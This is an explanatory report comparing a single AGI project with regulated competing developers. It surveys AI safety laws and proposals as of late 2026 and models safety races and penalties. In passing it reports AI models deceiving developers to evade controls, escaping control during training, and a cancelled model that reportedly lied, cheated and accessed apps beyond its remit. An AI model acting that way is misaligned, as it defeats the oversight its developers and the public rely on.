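# Regulating many AI developers as an alternative to a single AI project

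## What is the choice between one AI project and many regulated ones?

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the United States, and several Chinese companies compete with them. Most aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or its makers lose control of it. That risk raises the question of how many organisations should be building AGI at all, a question few other technologies have raised.

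The choice is between two ways of organising frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In a single project, only one organisation in a country, an alliance or the world may train the most advanced models. In regulated multipolar development, several independent organisations train them under binding common rules. Both need a government that is willing to stop organisations from training models, whether that means all but one of them or only those that break the rules.

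### Where the line runs

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson define centralising AI development as either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one, in a footnote to the forum version of their Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). When a reader pressed them, they said more precisely that development is centralised when just one project does pre-training. Pre-training is the large first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Later stages turn the result into something people can use.

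A government could let one project do all the pre-training and safety testing, then require it to share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would still count as a single project under the criterion, even though customers would see many brands. Five companies that each need a regulator's approval before a big training run are still five projects, although the reader who questioned Hadshar and Davidson would also count very strict regulation as centralisation.

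A single project can be national, allied or global. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes the national form, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The government might not have to nationalise any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and compel firms to accept defence contracts, so the government could effectively ban training elsewhere by taking up all the computing power needed for it. It is unclear whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts, and Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it would be wise.

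The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The measures they spelled out were multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top priority rating for AI supplies. Companies could still have trained their own models under these measures, so they did not amount to a single project, despite the name. The commissioners also wanted to move fast to beat China, whereas the safety case for a single project is mostly that it could go slowly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

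William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out an unusually detailed plan for a project run by allied countries and modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban all frontier training outside the project.

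Not every multinational effort fits the definition of a single AI project. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, pool their pre-training, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. Such a consortium would add one more frontier developer to the existing American and Chinese ones.

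A global project under the United Nations would have the widest reach. MacAskill grants that it would be more legitimate than a project run by allied countries and more likely to include China. But he thinks it is less feasible, because it would require more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council.

Which problems the monopoly can fix depends largely on how far it extends. A national project ends the rivalry among American companies but not the rivalry with China, which it may even intensify. Hadshar and Davidson expect that an American merger would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal model weights.

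### Why anyone wants a monopoly

The main attraction of a single project is that a developer with no close rival can slow down during the most dangerous stretch of progress. MacAskill sees great value in being able to stop at such moments, even if only for some months. Other advocates care more about who holds the technology. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

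The best-known argument that a single project is necessary rests on the assumption that the world is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with AI is easier or cheaper than defending against it. In a defence-favouring world, the opposite holds. The critic who answered Hadshar and Davidson in the forum discussion assumes that if one group set out to destroy humanity and an equally well-resourced group set out to protect it, the destroyers would win. The critic reasons that people die easily, that threats against a small number of them might be enough to seize control, and that engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons look easier to use than to stop.

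If that is right, the outcome depends on the worst AI system in the world. Suppose one developer builds an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, and three months later another builds a misaligned one. The head start would provide little protection, and each additional developer would add to the risk of irreversible catastrophe.

This is more an intuition about future weapons than a finding, and the critic concedes that killing all of humanity with present technology would be hard. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-built AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones, in which case several competent developers would be an asset. The balance could also differ between fields, or shift towards offence once AI can design weapons that nobody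 can yet build.

If defence does have the advantage, the rest of the world can contain a bad system, and the argument from necessity loses most of its force. But a system that can be contained could still do serious harm, and the defenders' own systems might also be badly made. Advocates of a single project can still point to four problems without assuming anything about doomsday weapons.

### Four problems that remain

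A developer that spends longer on safety gives its rivals time to overtake it, so each has an incentive to cut safety work, which leads to a race to the bottom. Suppose a company's new model needs three more months of testing while a rival's comparable model goes on sale next week. The company loses customers by waiting, whether or not the rival's model is safe. Amodei, who runs one of the companies in the race, calls this pressure "very real". He also thinks competition can improve safety practices, as when job candidates choose a company for its safety practices and the companies they turned down start to copy them.

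Coordination failure has more to do with trust. Developers may all prefer a slower pace and still not slow down, because none of them can be sure the others will. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described as a break with years of feuds. Two days later, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed to other forces still pushing toward acceleration. An endorsement is not binding, so a company that slows down because of one needs some way to check that its competitors have slowed down too.

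Having many developers could also increase the number of misalignment draws. A misalignment draw is one training of an advanced model, seen as a gamble with some chance of producing a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The critic on the forum compares it to drawing a ball from an urn of good and bad AIs. If every draw carried a 5% risk (an invented figure), five developers would run that risk five times where a single project might run it once, even if all five meant well. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully developers train and inspect their models. That is a good reply to the idea of fixed odds, but it leaves open whether rules can make each draw safe enough to offset the greater number of draws.

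Unilateral release happens when one developer releases a dangerous model that most others would have judged unsafe. For example, ten developers might each have a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Nine hold theirs back, but the tenth sincerely believes that the others exaggerate the danger. It publishes its model as open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, so nobody can undo the release. The most optimistic developer has then decided for everyone. Philosophers call this pattern the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur without greed or haste because a difference of opinion is enough to cause it.

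Racing makes each training run riskier and leads to more of them, but the race and the risk in each run need different remedies. If there were no profit in being first, developers would stop racing, but one could still misjudge its model. If developers could see one another's work perfectly, they could slow down together, though each training run would still carry risk. A veto over releases could stop a developer from releasing a model it had misjudged, but would come too late if the model had already done damage. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a sufficiently powerful system could escape control during training or while only its developer's staff were using it.

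### Five instruments

Governments that want to keep several developers and still deal with these problems have five main instruments.

- A licence is a permission, granted on conditions and revocable, without which a developer may not train, use or release a covered model.
- A binding standard is a minimum safety requirement that the law fixes and backs with penalties.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct has caused.
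- An information-sharing compact is an agreement among developers, or between them and governments, to exchange safety findings, incidents and warnings.
- International agreements commit states to hold their own developers to common rules, so that a developer cannot escape them by moving abroad.

The details of each option can matter more than its name. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic called in June 2026 for government authority to block risky models, which sounds close to licensing. By October the company was circulating a draft bill that, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than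 50 people. A licence requires a developer to satisfy the regulator before it goes ahead, while the draft would let the developer go ahead unless officials could establish such a risk.

Weak rules, or rules that look weak, are among the better arguments for a single AI project. Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Ackerman opened his case for nationalisation with the 50-person threshold.

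The effect of standards also depends on their details. In their voluntary safety policies, developers already specify how much a model can grow before it needs new tests for dangerous abilities, but they use different thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A binding standard would set one threshold for all developers, so none could gain time on its rivals by testing less often.

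Amodei's essay combines several of the instruments. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and a managed pace for the whole frontier. Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. The speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of making better AI systems and progress becomes self-reinforcing. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

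Amodei has a stake in this choice, since a single project might well close or absorb his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### How to compare the two

Either arrangement can be made to look better by comparing a good version of it with a bad version of the other, such as a careful public project with a regulator that nobody obeys, or a wise and well-funded regulator with an unchecked monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the difference between the two arrangements. Their best guess is that centralising would do net harm because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain. MacAskill, writing for the same organisation, tentatively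 prefers an allied project to regulated private companies, though concentration of power is among his main hesitations.

Comparing the two approaches fairly therefore means taking one problem at a time and asking three questions about each rule. The first is whether the rule would solve the problem if developers obeyed it. The second is how much enforcement it would take to make them obey, in inspectors, penalties and access to companies' internal work. A standard that works only if inspectors catch every breach is much less useful than one that works when they catch a third of them. The third is whether a single project would do better against the same problem.

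A comparison of one AI project with many regulated ones has to assume the same government in both cases. Hadshar and Davidson note that if one arrangement would work well, the other probably would too, since both depend on the US government doing its job well, as manager or as regulator. Officials who cannot get honest test results from five companies may not do any better with one large project that has no domestic rival to expose its mistakes. A rule's failure also doesn't favor a single project if the project would have the same problem. For instance, a national project would still have Chinese competitors to race against and could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous model.

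## Which rules bind frontier AI developers today?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Binding rules are in force in California and the European Union, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws mostly require developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report accidents. In the United States, a government power to block dangerous models has only been proposed, in drafts and essays, though many people who offer regulation as an alternative to a single project have such a power in mind.

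### California and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Everyone who trains such a model has some duties, but most duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

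A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

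California counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. California uses these figures only to determine which risks a company must assess and write about, whereas the bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 used them to define the danger that would justify blocking a model.

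Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow in places. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. But the definition also in effect covers one kind of serious misalignment, because a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

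Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest developer classed as large, one violation would cost no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that each developer sets its own standard. The law sets no test that a model must pass and no maximum level of risk. A company that finds its framework too demanding can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This prevents a company from quietly breaking its promises, which is useful when rivals distrust one another, but the company can still weaken those promises openly.

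Employees may be the best source of information about breaches, because they could tell the state things it would struggle to learn from companies' published documents. Developers must not retaliate against safety staff who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

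California has begun to investigate at least one frontier developer. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence but does not mean the company broke the law.

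The European Union's AI Act (2024) reaches further than SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act applies to any developer that places such a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

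The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million under the Act and $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the powers now in force, this is the closest to the blocking power that American politicians are still debating. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall is of little use once people have downloaded open weights.

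### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments to align the two. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk finds that both laws use the same compute threshold and the same $500 million revenue threshold, and that they define catastrophic risk similarly. But the RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and does not protect whistleblowers.

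New York is also creating an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which will be able to write further regulations. A large developer will have to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, renew the statement every two years, and pay a share of the law's administrative costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the developer has to identify its owners and supply contact details but does not have to show that its model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

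For more serious breaches, such as failing to follow its own framework, a large developer in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The Attorney General can seek these penalties, but the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue. It therefore does little to make developers liable to victims, and the same is true of SB 53.

Illinois requires outside audits, which California and New York do not. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later.

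That may be late, since Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends continued for only another year or two. Auditors will also check compliance with rules that leave much of the substance to the developer, so they could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly even if the framework was too weak.

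### What developers have only promised

The federal government has so far relied on companies' consent. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release, if their developers agree. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump called off signing an earlier version in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

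The White House described the order as a way for companies to share models with advanced cyber abilities, so that the government could secure critical infrastructure and strengthen its own defences. It said it was not overseeing all new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the process of deciding which models qualify for scrutiny. A reviewer who found a serious problem could warn the company, but the process is voluntary, so the company would not have to delay the release.

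Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, was glad that participation was voluntary. But he worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. His concern would apply more strongly to a mandatory review, and also to a single project, since the government would then choose which organisation could train frontier models at all.

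The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, covers more of what happens inside companies. Six AI firms signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards.

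The Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a signatory that skipped an audit might be embarrassed but would not break any law. CBS News reported the signing under the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

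The Accord could still become the basis for a law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation. Amodei says the Accord also advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators across the industry. If he is right, the companies have already accepted in principle a kind of oversight they might otherwise have fought in Congress.

Companies can also impose limits on themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

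Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment that might grow longer. Nobody outside the company can enforce that period. The gap between 14 days and 60 is also good evidence that a developer acting alone will do less than its chief executive thinks the whole industry should.

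### What Congress could still enact

The Senate has been discussing much stronger rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would cover only the most capable models.

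The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The Republican side included the majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session for working on legislation, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

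How effective the blocking power is will depend on who runs the tests. If officials rely on results supplied by the developer, they may never learn of a problem that would justify a block. Without a text, the effect of the duty of care is also uncertain. It could let victims sue for compensation, or only the government could be able to enforce it.

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that regulators treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with mandatory technical tests and the power to keep unsafe models off the market. Anthropic had previously backed the California, New York and Illinois laws because it thought the risks were too ill-defined for more specific regulation. Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software security flaws had alarmed governments and banks.

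Under this plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation inspected by the government. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would partly answer Londoño's concern about the NSA.

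By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. His five principles for legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises what each would require:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
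- Government agencies or licensed third parties would have to test models, and there would be a power to block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies in much the same way as bank supervisors.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

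The power to block training is the largest change since June, and it could address dangers that arise before a model is released. But it would require much more of regulators, who would have to judge models that were unfinished or only planned. A developer that had to satisfy them before each large training run would effectively need a licence to train.

The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, between the two essays, would have given the government a much narrower power to block models than either essay proposed, so the company's position has not moved steadily in this direction. References to its support for regulation are therefore unclear unless they specify the proposal. None of these federal proposals had become law by early December.

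### Should federal law override the states?

A long-running dispute over American AI law concerns preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws with national ones. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict states from regulating AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his complaint about "50 discordant State" standards.

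An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. The White House has asked Congress to do so. Its 2026 policy framework would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would replace them with a duty of care and a blocking power.

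Supporters of preemption argue that companies will innovate less if they must follow many different state rules. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development while America's rivals pressed ahead. He compared the situation to the one that led the founders to replace the Articles of Confederation, which left most power with the states, with the Constitution.

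State rules on frontier safety are less fragmented than this suggests. New York amended its law to match California's, Illinois modelled its law on both, and Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California compliance work in New York. California and New York also let their officials accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict, though Davis Polk notes that no such federal system exists. A preemption clause in SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

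A better argument for federal law is that states are poorly placed to do some of the regulating. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require classified knowledge, and a state that blocked a model could do little about its release in other states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes broad preemption, accepts a special federal role in cybersecurity, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. But it wants states to keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework, and it argues that following federal rules should not by itself protect a company from state lawsuits.

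If Congress overrode the state laws before setting a federal standard, American developers would have fewer binding duties than they have today. Amodei proposes making federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", in Parekh's summary, so that states could go further. That would protect the existing laws but not give companies the single national rulebook that supporters of preemption want.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expected that any new attempt to stop states from regulating AI would have to come with substantive federal policy, because ordinary legislation then needed the votes of seven Democratic senators. The Democrats' position grew stronger in the November 2026 midterm elections, when they won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, and any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

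The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026) expects in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer (November 2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Trump has signed only voluntary arrangements for reviewing frontier models. A strong federal law is therefore a real possibility, but Congress has not passed one, and a comparison of a single project with American regulation should not assume that it has.

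### The measures and the five instruments

| Measure and status | Licence | Binding standard | Liability for harm | Information-sharing | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No | Developers must follow their own published frameworks | No new right for victims to sue | Mandatory incident reports to the state | No |
| EU AI Act, in force | No approval before release, but a power to recall | Duties to test models and reduce risks | Fines, but no compensation scheme | Mandatory incident reports to the AI Office | One law for 27 countries |
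| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration only | Much like California | No private right to sue | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois Act, from January 2027 | No | Like California, with yearly audits from 2028 | Penalties sought by the state | Mandatory reports to the state | No |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026, voluntary | No | No | No | Models shared for up to 30 days before release | No |
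| White House Accord, voluntary | No | Audits and board oversight, without legal force | No | External reviews, without legal force | No |
| White House policy framework, proposed | No new regulator | A national standard to replace state laws | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |
| Senate draft, proposed | Power to block releases | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Depends on the wording of the duty of care | Government role in testing under negotiation | No |
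| Amodei's June 2026 plan, proposed | Power to block or reverse releases | Mandatory tests and security standards | Not among its main elements | Prompt incident reports | No |
| Amodei's five principles, proposed | Power to block training and releases | Tests, waiting periods and capability thresholds | Not among the five | Incident disclosure and embedded evaluators | Pursued separately from the bill |

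## Can binding standards stop competition from eroding safety?

Binding standards can probably stop competition from eroding safety among developers regulated by the same government. This requires that inspectors can tell when a developer has cut corners, and that penalties exceed what the developer hoped to gain. The fines in today's laws are far too small, and nobody yet knows how well inspectors could detect violations.

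Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not routinely race to the bottom on safety. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), this is most plausibly because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

### How a race wears safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the race to the bottom. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

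Precautions therefore set a team back in the race, and only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. It does not care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If every team chooses this level of safety, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

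The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the chance to 60%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then decides the outcome and skipping precautions gains a team little.

More surprisingly, the danger rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two hostile teams and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team has a reason to drop precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

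Adding teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to come first against more competitors. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they develop the technology only up to a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. So developers probably need to see whether their rivals are obeying the rules more than they need to see how capable their rivals' models are.

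Now add a legal floor, f, below which no team may set its safety. Whenever the race would have pushed teams lower, they all stay at f, and the chance of disaster is 1 − f. With a floor of 0.9, five hostile teams run a 10% risk instead of 80%, and so do ten. The floor does not change who wins either, because every team gives up the same amount of speed and the most capable one still comes first. (More developers could still add danger through more misalignment draws, which the model leaves out because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.)

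### How large a penalty would it take?

A minimum safety standard helps only if developers follow it. A game with two developers and invented numbers can show what it would take to make them do so. Winning is worth 100, but a disaster is worth 0. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless winner has a 20% chance. If both developers are careful or both are careless, each wins half the time, but a careless developer beats a careful one 80% of the time.

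| Choices | Expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 49 each | 2% |
| One careless, one careful | 64 for the careless developer, 19.6 for the careful one | 16.4% |
| Both careless | 40 each | 20% |

If both developers are careful, each gets 100 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 49. If only one is careless, it gets 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 and its rival gets 100 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 19.6. If both are careless, each gets 40. A developer therefore gets 15 more by being careless if its rival is careful, and 20.4 more if its rival is careless. Both end up careless, although both would rather have 49.

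An expected fine above 20.4 reverses this. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 41. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 204, which is more than twice the prize and perhaps more than the developer owns.

When the expected fine is between 15 and 20.4, a developer will be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and careless otherwise. Developers therefore need to believe that the regulator is watching their rivals as closely as it watches them.

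Current fines are far below these levels. If the prize of 100 stands for $100 billion, again an invented figure, the expected fine would have to exceed $20.4 billion. The European Union's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, about 1.5% of the required amount, and California's maximum is far smaller. Even if inspectors caught every breach, a developer that cared only about money would treat such fines as a minor cost of racing.

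Losing the licence is a much better deterrent. Suppose a developer caught being careless loses its licence, and its rival wins. Against a careful rival, carelessness is now worth 64 only if inspectors miss it. Once they catch about 24% of violations, its expected value falls below the 49 from being careful. The threshold against a careless rival is almost the same, because a careful developer now gets the whole prize whenever inspectors catch its rival.

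If no one received the prize when a winner lost its licence, inspectors would need to catch 51% of violations to deter a developer that expected its rival to cheat. When a second developer is ready to take over, the regulator needs only about half that detection rate. A government with a single project has no such replacement, and would be reluctant to shut down the only organisation it allows to train frontier models.

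If inspectors also wrongly disqualified one careful developer in ten, the detection rate they needed would rise only to between 27% and 28%.

Customers could impose a similar penalty if they knew enough about developers' safety practices. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe developers may be exposed, and then nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. But customers mostly learn about flaws that show up in use, whereas inspectors can check how a company trains and tests a model before anyone uses it.

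Inspectors would have to find violations quickly, because revoking a licence after a disaster is too late to prevent it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, counts three OpenAI releases in September 2026 alone: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. With the annual audits that Illinois will require, a developer could release several more models before an auditor found a violation. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to catch it in time.

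People may also not respond to penalties as the game assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

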